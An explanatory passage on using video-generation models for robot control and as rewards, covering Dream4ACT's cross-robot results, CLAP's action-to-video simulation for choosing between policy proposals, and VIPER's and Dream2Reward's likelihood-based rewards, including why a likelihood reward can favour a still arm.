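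Dream4ACT succeeded in 36 of 40 trials on two tasks, placing a block and wiping a plate, with a single real UR5e arm. The method can therefore work on the UR5 family, but this arm had 60 demonstrations of each task, and Zhu and colleagues didn't run the joint-number variant on it.

Training one model on several robots could also lower success on one task while raising it on another. Compared with a model trained only on Aloha data, the joint model reduced the Aloha's success rate at stacking two blocks from 28% to 4% but increased its rate at opening a laptop from 44% to 96%. On the real robots, generating video for 80 steps and recovering the robot's movements from it took almost 10 seconds, and the robot carried out all 80 steps before planning again. Every robot tested had also appeared in training. A URDF would let the program draw an unfamiliar robot, but nobody has yet shown that the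 video model can plan for one.

### CLAP: from actions to video

UniPi turns a sentence into actions, whereas *CLAP* (Liu and Shorinwa, 2026) generates a video of what proposed actions would do. Other policies propose the actions, and CLAP serves as a simulator for choosing between them.

To handle different robots, CLAP converts joint angles to seven numbers that describe the hand's position and rotation and the gripper's opening. It rescales these numbers to between −1 and 1, separately for each robot. One version first learns from videos without commands, using latent actions, and then switches to the hand movements.

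In tests with a Franka arm, two VLAs, π₀.₅ and MolmoAct-2, each proposed two action sequences. CLAP generated a video of each sequence, and GPT-5 mini scored the outcome from the first and last frames. The robot carried out the sequence with the highest score. Over 20 trials on each of five tasks, this method did at least as well as either VLA alone. Some of the benefit came from the VLAs' different weaknesses, since π₀.₅ struggled to pick up a roll of tape and MolmoAct-2 struggled with a lobster.

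This approach also uses a text reward, but the reward scores a predicted video instead of a real outcome. If the video shows the gripper holding an object it would actually have missed, even a perfect judge will choose the wrong actions. Liu and Shorinwa report that CLAP still hallucinates.

CLAP also depends on robot data. Its predictions were much worse when the latent actions came from a model trained only on human videos. For full control of a two-armed YAM robot, where each action consists of 14 numbers, or a G1 humanoid, where it consists of 26, the researchers had to replace the part of the network that reads actions and train further on recordings of the new robot. CLAP only predicts the results of actions, so the new robot also needs a policy that can propose sensible ones.

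### A video model's surprise as a reward

A video model can also provide a reward without generating any video. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called VIPER on videos of experts. An agent then practises by trial and error, and its reward depends on how probable the model finds each new image:

r_t = ln p(x_{t+1} | x₁, …, x_t) + β × exploration bonus

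Behaviour that resembles the expert videos gets a high reward. The exploration bonus is needed because the most probable sequence can be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, which practically never happens.

Standing still causes a similar problem, because the next image is then easy to predict. Suppose the model gives the next image a probability of 0.9 when the arm stays still and 0.5 when it moves towards the drawer as an expert would. The reward per step is then about −0.1 for staying still and −0.7 for moving correctly. On simulated arm tasks, Escontrela and colleagues found that policies trained at the full frame rate rarely moved the arm. Training the video model on every fourth frame helped, because the expert's arm then moves visibly between frames.

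With this change, VIPER beat agents trained on the true sparse reward across six arm tasks and came close to expert performance on 15 other control tasks. The researchers also report useful rewards for a combination of robot and task that had no expert videos. But VIPER identifies each task by a numbered label, so it isn't a text reward. It also had at least 50 expert videos for most tasks.

Later methods add the text. *TeViR* (2025) bases its reward on a diffusion model that generates video from a first image and a description. *Dream2Reward*, by Zhang and colleagues, also uses a description. With a for the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes in the scene, and m for the smaller change divided by the larger, its reward is

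r = a × m − 0.3 × (1 − m)

The second term penalises an arm that stands still when the model predicts movement, however easy its next image is to predict.
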